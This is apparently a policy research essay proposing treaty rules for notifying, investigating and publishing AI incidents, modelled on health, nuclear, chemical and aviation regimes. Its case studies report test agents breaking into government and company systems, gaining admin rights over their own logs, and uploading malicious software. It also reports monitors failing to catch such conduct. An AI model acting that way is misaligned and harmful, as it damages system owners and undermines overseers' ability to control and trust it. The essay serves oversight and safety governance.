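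| Australia notifies the body, if nobody else has | 14 September | No such body existed |

OpenAI would have been four weeks late, and Australia would have missed its deadline too. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began to validate it on Monday. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. HeadTopics reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, so contact between leaders did not make up for the lack of a working channel.

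A national focal point for AI would have solved most of this problem on the Australian side. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. If each country had one published contact, staffed around the clock and responsible for informing the rest of the government, they would not have had to choose whom to notify.

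Even the adapted deadlines are too slow for the owner of a vulnerable system. The portal stayed online until 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the flaw, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the usual time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is roughly right, a developer that knows which system its agent entered should tell the owner at once and classify the incident later.

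OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company's later conduct suggests that short deadlines are practical. After it began monitoring training runs in real time, it alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time.

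First notices also need updates. Marles said in September that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". But according to the November documents, the agent had tried to get non-public data from the health agency that owned one of those websites. A body that closed the file after the first account would have wrongly recorded the contact as normal.

OpenAI took 55 days to notice the breach, and no notification deadline would have shortened that delay. Faster detection requires a duty to monitor tests and keep records, and a definition of when a company "knows" of an incident. Otherwise a developer could postpone the deadline by not looking. A workable definition would count the deadline from when an employee first has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable event, or when an automated monitor first flags one. Monitoring should be required while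 a test is running because smaller developers could not afford a later review like OpenAI's, which the company said was costing more than $500,000 a day and covered about 50 petabytes of data.

### Direct reports or reports through the host state

A treaty would normally route reports through the host state. That state's government can compel a developer to report, ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes before a warning goes abroad. But it may delay or withhold a report that embarrasses a company it favors. In the Medicare case, reporting through the state would have taken up to three days longer than reporting directly.

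The better arrangement is for the developer to send one short notice to the owner of the affected system, the developer's own government and the international body at the same time. The host state would follow with its assessment within 72 hours. Each host state could write this duty into its reporting law. The owner's government should also get the notice, through its focal point, since an owner that is a small agency may not understand it.

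An AI body should accept reports from victims, researchers and employees as well as from developers. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters published the story, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A body with WHO's powers could have sent the Reuters report to the US government and asked for an answer within 24 hours. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the operator should usually be the one to report, because the original developer may not know about the incident.

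Australia may soon have a national law that could supply reports to such a system. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, says the review recommended only that the government consider mandatory reporting. The government clearly intends to legislate, but it has not set the reporting period. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a mandatory regime.

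### What affected states could demand

An affected state needs a right to be told about an incident, because it often cannot discover one itself. It should also be able to open a case without knowing whose agent was responsible. The body would send the details, such as the time and the server's address, to every host state, which would have its developers check their records. A host state could acknowledge the request within 24 hours, as under the health rules, but the search itself might take much longer.

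These rights matter most to countries outside the existing international AI governance groups. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body examined seven major non-UN AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them. Their governments would have few other ways to learn about a danger to their hospitals or banks.

Affected states would also have to keep a focal point open and confirm that they had received a warning. Some may prefer to keep an incident quiet. While Services Australia was still investigating, its chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Delaying publication is reasonable while a flaw is open to attack, but the government should still have to tell the body.

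The health regulations also deal with overreaction, which South Africa experienced after it reported the Omicron variant. A state that significantly restricts international traffic beyond WHO's advice must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026). An AI treaty could require the same of a government that blocks a model or a developer after an incident. The developer and its host state could then contest those reasons, although the requirement would not prevent the block.

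### Which host states must join

The United States must join, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and both have disclosed that their systems reached outside parties during tests. Without the US government, a treaty would have covered neither the Medicare breach nor the Hugging Face one. China is the next most important member, since most frontier developers are based there or in the United States. If China stayed out, the body would learn of accidents at Chinese companies mainly from victims and the press. France and Canada, where Mistral and Cohere are based, could help show that the system works but could not make up for the absence of the United States or China.

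The treaty need not wait for both. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force. The nuclear notification convention needed only three states to take effect. If an AI treaty had a similarly low threshold, its first members could set up contact points and test them while the larger host states decided whether to join.

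Until then, market-access conditions like those Macron proposed could produce some reports, which a country such as Australia could pass on to the body. This approach could miss incidents that affect none of the participating markets, and some companies might leave a small market rather than comply. The United States, which has already criticised Australia's rules for social media companies, might also retaliate.

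### What non-members could send and receive

The body should accept reports from anyone, including governments and developers outside the treaty, because refusing a true warning would only hurt its members. It should also send urgent warnings to non-members whose systems are at risk. An unprotected hospital in a non-member state is as vulnerable as one in a member state, and an intruder could use the hospital's network to reach others.

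Membership would still need some advantages, or governments would have little reason to accept its duties. Members could have the right to demand answers from host states, receive technical help with an incident and vote on the reporting rules. A non-member would get only the warning and the instructions for protecting itself.

A state could also accept the reporting rules without joining the organisation that runs them. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) records that the amended regulations had 196 parties when they took effect, including all 194 WHO members. The other two parties, Liechtenstein and the Holy See, are not members. A US administration that objects to global governance of AI might find this smaller commitment easier to accept, although the United States rejected the latest health amendments despite having pressed for a stricter deadline.

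## What powers would the body need to investigate a report?

With a right to question governments, like WHO's, an AI body would get answers but have no way to test whether they were true. Investigating a report properly takes four steps, each requiring different access: asking for clarification, checking the report against other records, finding the cause, and verifying that the developer has fixed the problem.

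| Step | What the body wants to know | Access it needs in an AI case | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Which system acted, when, and what it reached | Written answers, the model version, a promise to keep the records | Questions between members of the chemical weapons treaty |
| Checking | Whether the account is accurate and complete | Developer's and victim's logs, cloud and compute records | IAEA declarations and inspections |
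| Cause | Why the system acted as it did | Full transcripts, staff interviews, training records, the model and a way to rerun the test | Aviation accident investigations |
| Fix | Whether it could happen again | New settings, the updated model, repeat tests | Follow-up of aviation safety recommendations |

### Asking for clarification

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member ask another to explain something that looks suspicious. The other member must answer within ten days, and no inspector needs to travel. An AI treaty could copy this procedure with a shorter deadline for incidents that are still under way.

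A useful request would cover the model's version, the dates of the test, the safeguards that were switched off and the outside systems the model reached. It should also require the developer to preserve its records, because an AI system under investigation may have been able to change them. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, METR notes that OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. Preserving records would require little from a developer beyond storage.

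Early answers, like first notices, may need correcting. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written.

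### Checking a report against other records

The IAEA's safeguards are the most developed system for checking what governments declare. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement.

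The Protocol, which is in force in more than 140 states, requires them to declare more of their activities, covering uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit further locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take samples that reveal traces of nuclear material. Inspectors make over a hundred such visits in a typical year, so a request for one does not amount to an accusation.

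An AI body could similarly compare a developer's logs with records the developer does not control. The victim's server logs show when an intruder arrived and what it did. A cloud provider's records show which machines were running, and compute records can indicate how many copies of a model were active. METR found that the date Hugging Face gave for cutting off the intruders matched the agents' transcripts.

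METR also checked whether it had the right transcripts by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A small inspection team could use the same method without searching a developer's entire system, although the method cannot detect activity that left no trace in the sampled records.

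Whether a developer has reported all its incidents is harder to check. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, which had not yet started, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the result of this larger search, so an international body would want to check a sample of the transcripts.

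### How often governments have used the strongest powers

When ordinary inspections don't resolve a question, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may cover places the state has not declared. The state still has to agree to let the inspectors in. If it refuses, the agency's board can declare access essential and urgent, and can report the state to the UN Security Council.

The chemical weapons treaty grants broader formal powers. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspected state can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or logging off computers.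 Logging off computers would be poorly suited to AI inspections, because the computers hold most of the evidence.

| Power | How often inspectors have used it | What happened when a state resisted |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | Once in Romania in 1992, at the government's own request | North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Visit under the Additional Protocol | More than a hundred times in a typical year | Iran blocked visits to two sites in 2020, then allowed them after about seven months |
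| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Never | No state has requested one |
| Chemical weapons investigations in Syria | Repeatedly since 2014 | Syria refused to work with the team that assigned blame, and treaty members suspended its voting rights in 2021 |

North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites that the IAEA suspected of holding nuclear waste. The agency reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply, but the inspection never took place. Iran also refused access at first, but allowed it in 2020 after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

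No state has used challenge inspections, which suggests that governments hesitate to use a procedure that amounts to a public accusation. They may also fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, but if an AI treaty relied on challenge inspections, governments might never request one. Frequent, low-profile visits would probably produce more information.

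In Syria, investigators worked without full access. The fact-finding mission, set up in 2014 with the government's consent, had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. When fighting or delays kept its staff away from a site, they interviewed witnesses elsewhere and analysed samples, medical records and videos. In 2018 treaty members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks even though the government would not cooperate.

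An AI body might be able to use a victim's logs and employees' accounts of events to establish that an intrusion happened and which company's systems it came from. Explaining why the model acted that way would be much harder, because that evidence is usually on the developer's own machines.

### How aviation finds causes without an inspectorate

Civil aviation has a treaty-based system for investigating accidents but no international corps of investigators. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives the lead to the country where the accident happens, which can delegate the work to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each appoint an accredited representative, who may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all relevant evidence.

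A country whose citizens died or were seriously injured has narrower rights. It can send an expert, who may visit the scene and receive the facts approved for release. The lead investigator should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. Other countries with a role in the case normally get 60 days to comment on the draft. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, so questions of blame are handled separately.

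Two cases show how much an investigation depends on the state that leads it. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens and whose investigators were experienced. The Dutch published a final report 15 months after the crash. In January 2020, Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran led the investigation itself. Iran took more than six months to have the flight recorders read. Ukraine and Canada rejected its final report as inadequate, but Annex 13 provided no way to make Iran do better.

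Aviation's rule on which country leads an investigation would need to change for AI. The country where the accident happened leads, largely because the wreckage is there. When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the harm was in Australia, but most of the evidence about why it happened was in the United States. Australian investigators working alone could have examined little beyond their own server. The country where the company is based is therefore usually best placed to lead, though it also has the most reason to protect the company.

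### What outside investigators obtained in 2026

The independent reviews after the Hugging Face breach show how much access investigators can get with a company's consent. METR and Redwood initially had two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice. They read or analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI charged nothing for the roughly $400,000 of computing they used, and METR took no other payment.

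OpenAI nevertheless controlled the questions and set the formal period, 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the evidence METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement set seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were.

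The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the breach. They could request data but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. For a full investigation of causes, the lack of access to the model and its training matters more than the short time on site, because extra interviews would not let investigators change one condition of the test and see whether the agents behaved differently.

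There was also so much data that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR saw no sign that the analysts had lied but was not confident it would have detected lying. An international body should have its own analysis tools, ideally built on a model from a developer not involved in the incident. It would also need secure computers, since few developers would let a competitor's model read their transcripts over an ordinary connection.

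OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. A security company can check how an intruder moved through a network, while researchers such as those at METR study why a model behaved that way. An international body would need access to both kinds of expertise. However, a company hired by the developer cannot replace an investigator that the developer did not choose.

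Other reviews in 2026 had different terms.

| Review | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, August | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could say whether the redactions mattered |
| Part of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October | The company's internal report only | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
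| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, November | Sensitive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Employee-like access to Anthropic, from October | Systems similar to those its own risk teams use | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices, but narrow redactions |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms for the risk report. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, so the veto did no visible harm in that case. A veto would still be unacceptable in an incident investigation, because a company could use it on the report the public most needed.

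The newer arrangement is much stronger. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and broad access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

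Anthropic has separately agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, which lets it look for earlier warning signs, and employees may share confidential information with it. This is a large improvement on having six days and a period chosen by the developer.

Redactions can still leave outsiders dependent on the reviewer's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it was not an incident investigation. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence, saying that it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work".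 He argued that publishing the details would make the risks worse. Both points are reasonable, and together they favour letting a second qualified team read the unredacted evidence.

Needing a company's consent also affects how investigators write. METR disclosed in its Hugging Face report that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An investigator with a legal right of entry would still need a working relationship with the company, but would not have to worry about losing access to the next case.

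### Finding a cause may not be possible

More access does not guarantee an explanation. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had access to its own models, training data and staff, but still found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

Anthropic learned more by rerunning the model from selected points in the transcript. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Rerunning the model is a stronger test than reading its stated reasons, and outsiders need access to the same model version to repeat it. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis, but they cannot tell from the transcript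 alone what the model would have done under different conditions.

An investigation should be able to end with several possible causes and an estimate of the strength of the evidence for each. A treaty that required one official cause would encourage investigators to claim more than they knew. It could also delay repairs, since a developer can close an internet connection long before anyone understands why a model used it.

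### Verifying a fix

In aviation, a state that receives a safety recommendation from another state should reply within 90 days, explaining what it has done or why it has done nothing. An AI treaty could require the same reply, and an inspector could check some repairs directly. For example, if a developer says it has cut a test environment off from the internet, the inspector can try to reach the internet from inside it.

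A change in a model's behaviour is harder to verify, because the model may misbehave in only some of its runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. Suppose a developer changes the model and repeats the test *n* times without a problem. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *r* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no problem is:

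*(1 − r)ⁿ*

If *r* were still 21%, 13 clean runs would happen by luck only about 5% of the time, so they would be good evidence that the change had an effect. To show with similar confidence that *r* was below 1%, the inspector would need about 300 clean runs. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so 300 of similar length would take 3,000 to 10,200 hours of machine time, though many could run at once.

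The test also has to resemble the real situation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly roughly 30% of the time. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated correctly that the environment was a simulation. They could behave better or worse on a real network.

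Safeguards around a model need testing as well. One of the company's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An inspector should therefore ask to replay the original incident through every safeguard a developer presents as a fix, and repeat the check when a new model replaces the old one.

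### What verification research can offer

Most research on verifying international AI agreements examines how states could detect forbidden training runs, which is harder than investigating a reported incident. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would log the whole run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check them against the chips' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification, which include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and human sources such as whistleblowers. It concludes that many of the necessary technologies still need to be built or seriously tested.

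| Tool | Use in an incident investigation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of model files | Checking that inspectors are testing the version the developer registered | Ready |
| Log reviews and staff interviews | Reconstructing events | Already in use, but AI analysis of large logs is unreliable |
| Satellite images, power use and chip sales records | Checking claims about the size and location of facilities | Usable, but they do not reveal what the chips computed |
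| Chips that keep trustworthy records of their work | Confirming which runs took place | Not ready for international verification |
| Proof that a developer trained a model as claimed | Testing explanations that depend on training | Not ready at frontier scale |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If a developer registered the fingerprint of each model before testing it, inspectors could later confirm that they had the same version. They would still need logs to confirm that this version was running during the incident. Governments could adopt this measure without waiting for new chips, because it does not require a developer to reveal the model.

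### An inspectorate or national investigators?

An international inspectorate could investigate a powerful country's company on behalf of a small country with few AI experts, and it could use the same methods everywhere. A national regulator can order a domestic company to hand over its logs, but it can't order a cloud provider or test contractor abroad to do so. The UN AI Advisory Body argued that governance has to be global to detect and respond to incidents arising from decisions in several jurisdictions.

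The strongest reason for an inspectorate is that it would be independent of the host state. Governments test models too. In the British case, the AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and it published its own report on the incident on 4 August. The institute deserves credit for that openness, but a government agency should not be the only official investigator of its own test.

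Inspection powers also face substantial practical objections. The United States and China are unlikely to give foreign inspectors free access to their leading laboratories, and the agency would have to compete with AI companies for scarce specialists. A permanent team with access to every developer would also become a target for spies. Even the IAEA, with decades of inspection experience, depends on invitations to study accidents. It sent a fact-finding mission to Japan after Fukushima with the government's agreement, separately from its safeguards inspections.

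National investigations that follow a common standard are the better starting point, provided that affected states have a right to take part. The standard should require an investigator who has no financial stake in the developer and has legal authority to demand records and interview staff. The investigator should decide what questions to ask and what period to examine, test the relevant model where safe, and publish without the developer's approval. Protecting investigation records would require separate rules. A small international team could help countries that lack experts, compare evidence from several countries and join an investigation when invited.

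For the Medicare breach, an American investigator would have led the inquiry and Australia would have appointed a representative. That representative could have suggested questions for OpenAI's engineers, seen the agent's transcript and compared it with the portal's logs. Australia would have had time to comment on the draft findings. If a host government ran the failed test itself, another member state should lead the inquiry, as the Netherlands did for MH17.

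Participation rights would not help if the host state refused to investigate or admit the representative. The international team could still work from victims' records and witnesses, as the chemical weapons investigators did in Syria. It should publish which requests the state had refused and which questions remained open. Importing governments could then consider what nobody had been able to check when deciding whether to keep admitting the developer's models.

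## Who should be able to read the reports?

An investigator may need to read nearly everything a developer recorded about an incident, but few other people do. If an AI agent gets into a hospital's server, the hospital needs to know how to shut the agent out, but not how the developer trained the model or which employee raised the alarm. A single confidentiality label for the whole report would therefore keep too much from some readers or show too much to others.

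### What a report may need to protect

Details of unrepaired flaws are the most urgent to keep secret. In the Hugging Face breach, as Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who read a full account that week could have tried the same route. The need for secrecy ends once the owners have repaired the software and replaced the credentials, because the details are then of little use to attackers.

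Details of a dangerous capability can stay harmful for years. If a user got a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the report might contain both the explanation and the prompt that produced it. The developer can block that prompt on its own model, but the explanation remains dangerous and the same prompt may work on a competitor's model. Trade secrets, such as a training method, usually lose their value sooner, as competitors catch up.

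Reports also contain information about people. An AI agent's transcript can include patient records or private messages that the agent read. A government that learned of an incident from an informant inside a foreign company will not share the next one if its first report exposes the informant. Employees who report against their employer's wishes also risk being exposed. Confidential reporting, in which only the international body knows the reporter's name, would usually work better for them than anonymous reporting, because the body's staff could still ask them questions.

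### What secrecy costs

These are all good reasons for secrecy, but a developer or government can also use any of them as an excuse. Secrecy would harm affected states first. If OpenAI had promptly reported the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal to an international body, and that body had kept the report secret, Australia would have been no safer.

Wei and Heim find that public AI incident databases often lack the details researchers need to learn from failures. They also note that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, while sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. An account of how an agent escaped can help attackers find weaknesses as well as help other developers fix them.

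Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether developers and regulators did their jobs. Outsiders could not ask why OpenAI's tests had continued after May 2026 until they learned that its staff had noticed a problem that month. The developer and its host state usually know the most about an incident and have the most to lose from publication, so neither should have the final say on what stays secret.

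### The chemical weapons rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants, so it handles both state and trade secrets. Its confidentiality rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty.

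An OPCW policy (2017) classifies information at three levels, depending on whether a leak would be prejudicial, substantially damaging or seriously damaging. The middle level covers, for example, detailed first reports on an inspection, including any incidents at the facility. The state that supplies the information chooses the level. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and nobody can lower it without the state's written consent.

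At the OPCW, a document's classification level determines how carefully readers must handle it, but not who may read it. Every member has a right to the declarations and other data it needs to judge whether the others are complying with the treaty, even if the supplier has given them the highest classification. The OPCW also forbids states from using classification to conceal a violation. Separating access from classification would suit AI well, because a small country could receive a very sensitive warning when its own hospitals were at risk.

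Indefinite secrecy by default would suit AI badly, because most software flaws need protection for only weeks or months. The rules for sharing information with outsiders are also too slow. The OPCW can give confidential information to a government outside the treaty only if the state concerned consents or the OPCW's members decide to allow it. An AI body with the same rule might have to hold a vote before it could warn a hospital in a non-member state.

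### When WHO can share without consent

Article 11 of the International Health Regulations gives WHO more freedom. The current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). WHO must send all participating states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a health risk. There is an exception for information that a government reported itself. Unless that government agrees, WHO cannot make it generally available to other states until at least one of these conditions applies:

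- WHO has declared an international health emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination has spread internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- Travel or trade that may carry the danger requires immediate international controls.

WHO must consult the state concerned before sharing its information with other states, but the state has no veto. WHO may tell the public only if the information is already available to states, other information about the event is already public, and people need an authoritative, independent account. WHO also runs a secure website where it shares its risk assessment and advice on each event confidentially with national focal points. It sends entries to the country concerned for an accuracy check.

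The 2024 amendments slightly strengthened WHO's position. If a state refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other states. The earlier wording was "may".

The second condition would need new wording for AI. Many reportable AI incidents cross a border within minutes, so "international spread" would remove confidentiality almost automatically. A better test is whether the same model, method or flaw threatens additional countries. The third condition needs less change because it could apply whenever a developer cannot stop its own model.

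WHO's rule on informants is a poor model. When WHO receives an unofficial report, it must pass the information to the state concerned, and it may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". An engineer who reports an AI developer needs the opposite rule, under which the body keeps the engineer's name confidential unless the engineer agrees to release it.

### What aviation publishes and what it protects

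Aviation investigators are expected to publish their conclusions. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the state leading an investigation can keep its preliminary report confidential but not its final one. If the final report misses the 12-month target, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

Some of the evidence stays protected. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) treats cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and draft reports as highly sensitive. Crews may speak less freely in the cockpit, and witnesses may stop cooperating, if they expect others to use their words against them. Investigators include these records in the final report only when the records are relevant to the analysis. Before anyone can use them for another purpose, such as a court case, an authority chosen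 by the state must decide that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

Readings from the flight data recorder do not have this protection during an investigation. An AI body could similarly protect interviews with the engineers who ran an agent but not the log of what the agent did. It would still have to remove private data and details of unrepaired flaws from the log before publishing it.

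Compliance with the publication rule is poor. IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper*, a statement by seven aviation organisations, reports that by June 2024 investigators had completed only 140 (52%) of 268 investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023. Some of the 2023 accidents were less than a year old by then, but that cannot explain most of the unfinished investigations. The organisations add that many interim statements contain little more than the preliminary report. An AI body's secretariat should therefore automatically publish what it has on the due date.

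### Four tiers for one incident

An AI body could combine the chemical weapons rules' equal right to essential information, WHO's power to share information without consent, and aviation's publication dates. Each incident would produce four documents, each for different readers.

| Tier | Contents | Readers | Release date | Who can change the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | What happened, the developer, the harm and the countries involved; later the cause and repairs | Anyone | First version within 30 days of notification, final version within 12 months | The head of the secretariat can postpone it for 30 days at a time if it would help an attacker |
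| Member report | Type of failure, controls that failed, risk to other countries, advice | Focal points of all member states | Within 7 days | The head of the secretariat, after consulting the host and affected states |
| Responder file | Server addresses, signs of intrusion, details of the flaw | Host and affected states, owners of the systems, the software's maker, named response teams | At once; open to all members 30 days after a repair or 90 days after notification, whichever is sooner | The head of the secretariat can open it sooner; only an appeals panel can extend the 90 days |
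| Sealed file | Reporter's identity, intelligence sources, personal data, dangerous capability details, trade secrets | Named secretariat staff | No automatic release; review every two years | The reporter or source's government for identities; the appeals panel for the rest |

Security researchers commonly use the 90-day limit to press companies to repair flaws. It is riskier here, because disclosing an unrepaired flaw to all members would reveal it to every member government with a hacking unit. The panel should therefore extend the limit when a repair is technically difficult, but not when the company has been slow.

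The secretariat does not need to hold everything in the sealed file. The OPCW lets sensitive photographs, plans and documents stay locked up at the facility they describe. An AI developer could likewise keep dangerous transcripts on a secure computer at its own site, and the secretariat could keep a digital fingerprint of them to check that nobody had altered the transcripts.

### An invented incident, from first notice to last review

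Suppose the treaty is in force in 2030 and a Canadian developer is testing an agent. The agent enters the computer systems of two hospitals in Portugal and one in Ghana through a flaw in appointment software. It reads the appointment lists of 1,900 patients and changes nothing. An engineer tells the secretariat in confidence that managers had removed a network restriction to speed up testing.

| Date | Event | Who learns what |
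|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2030 | The developer discovers the intrusion and sends its notice | The hospitals, the three governments and the software's maker get the responder file |
| 5 March | The maker lists 38 other countries where hospitals use the software | Their focal points learn how to disconnect it, but not how the flaw works |
| 11 March | The secretariat issues the member report | All members learn that an agent left its test environment, which the developer blames on a configuration mistake |
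| 18 March | The maker releases a repair | Hospitals in all 40 countries can install it |
| 3 April | The secretariat publishes the first summary | The public learns the developer's name, what the agent read and that a repair exists |
| 17 April | The responder file opens, 30 days after the repair | All members can study the flaw |
| 20 November | The secretariat publishes the final version | The public learns that managers removed the restriction deliberately |
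| 4 March 2032 | The appeals panel reviews the sealed file | The panel decides whether the agent's method of finding flaws is still dangerous |

The 38 other countries are affected states too, because an intruder could enter their hospitals in the same way. They do not need the technical description on 5 March, since disconnecting the software protects them. Naming the software gives attackers a hint, but the hospitals need the name to know what to disconnect.

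Investigators use the engineer's tip to decide which settings to examine, then cite the system's own records as evidence. This lets them correct the public account without mentioning the tip. If only two people knew about the missing restriction, the corrected passage might still reveal who spoke, so the secretariat should show it to the engineer before publication.

The hospitals should remain free to tell their patients before 3 April. If a Portuguese newspaper broke the story on 12 March, the secretariat could publish its summary the next day, as WHO may do when information is already public. The summary would leave out the software's name until 18 March.

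### Who decides what stays secret?

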